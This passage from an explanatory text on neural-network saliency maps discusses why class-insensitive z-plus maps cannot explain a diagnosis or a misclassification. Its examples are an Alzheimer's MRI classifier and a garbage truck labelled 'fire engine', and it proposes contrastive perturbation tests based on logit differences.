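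Another use is to find out which regions made the network diagnose the disease. Suppose the map highlights the hippocampus, a structure that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. The network may have found shrinkage there, which supports "patient", or a normal hippocampus, which supports "healthy". If the maps for the two outputs are the same, the doctor can't use them to tell these cases apart. With a softmax over two outputs, the diagnosis depends only on the difference between the logits, so the doctor needs the preference claim.

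Comparing people instead of classes doesn't solve this. The average map for many patients can differ from the average map for many healthy volunteers even under a completely class-insensitive rule, because the scans differ and produce different activations. The comparison would show that the network responds differently to the two groups' scans, but not that the highlighted differences drove the diagnosis. Making both class maps for the same scan is a simple way to check whether the rule is class-insensitive.

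### Asking why the network chose one class over another

The weaker claim is most misleading when someone wants to explain a mistake. Suppose a network labels a garbage truck "fire engine", and an auditor asks for a z-plus map of the prediction. The map highlights the truck, but the map for "garbage truck" would too, so it gives no information about why the network scored the wrong label higher. The cause could be red paint, a ladder on the roof, or something else. The auditor may nevertheless conclude from the map that the network used the right part of the image and made an understandable error.

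*CASE* gives error auditing as a main reason to demand maps that differ between classes. It also cites HIVE, a study with human participants, which found that visual explanations can increase trust in a model even when the model is wrong. A class-insensitive map makes this problem worse because it looks equally sensible whether the prediction is right or wrong.

Because the auditor is asking about preference, a test of an explanation method should track the difference between the two logits. It would blur the pixels that supposedly favour "fire engine" over "garbage truck" and check whether the difference shrinks faster than when other parts of the truck are blurred. The usual perturbation test is unsuitable because blurring almost any conspicuous part of the truck could lower the "fire engine" score. A contrastive z-plus map might pass if the deciding evidence were separate from the truck,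 such as a fire station in the background, but it would be much less likely to show a deciding detail of the truck itself.
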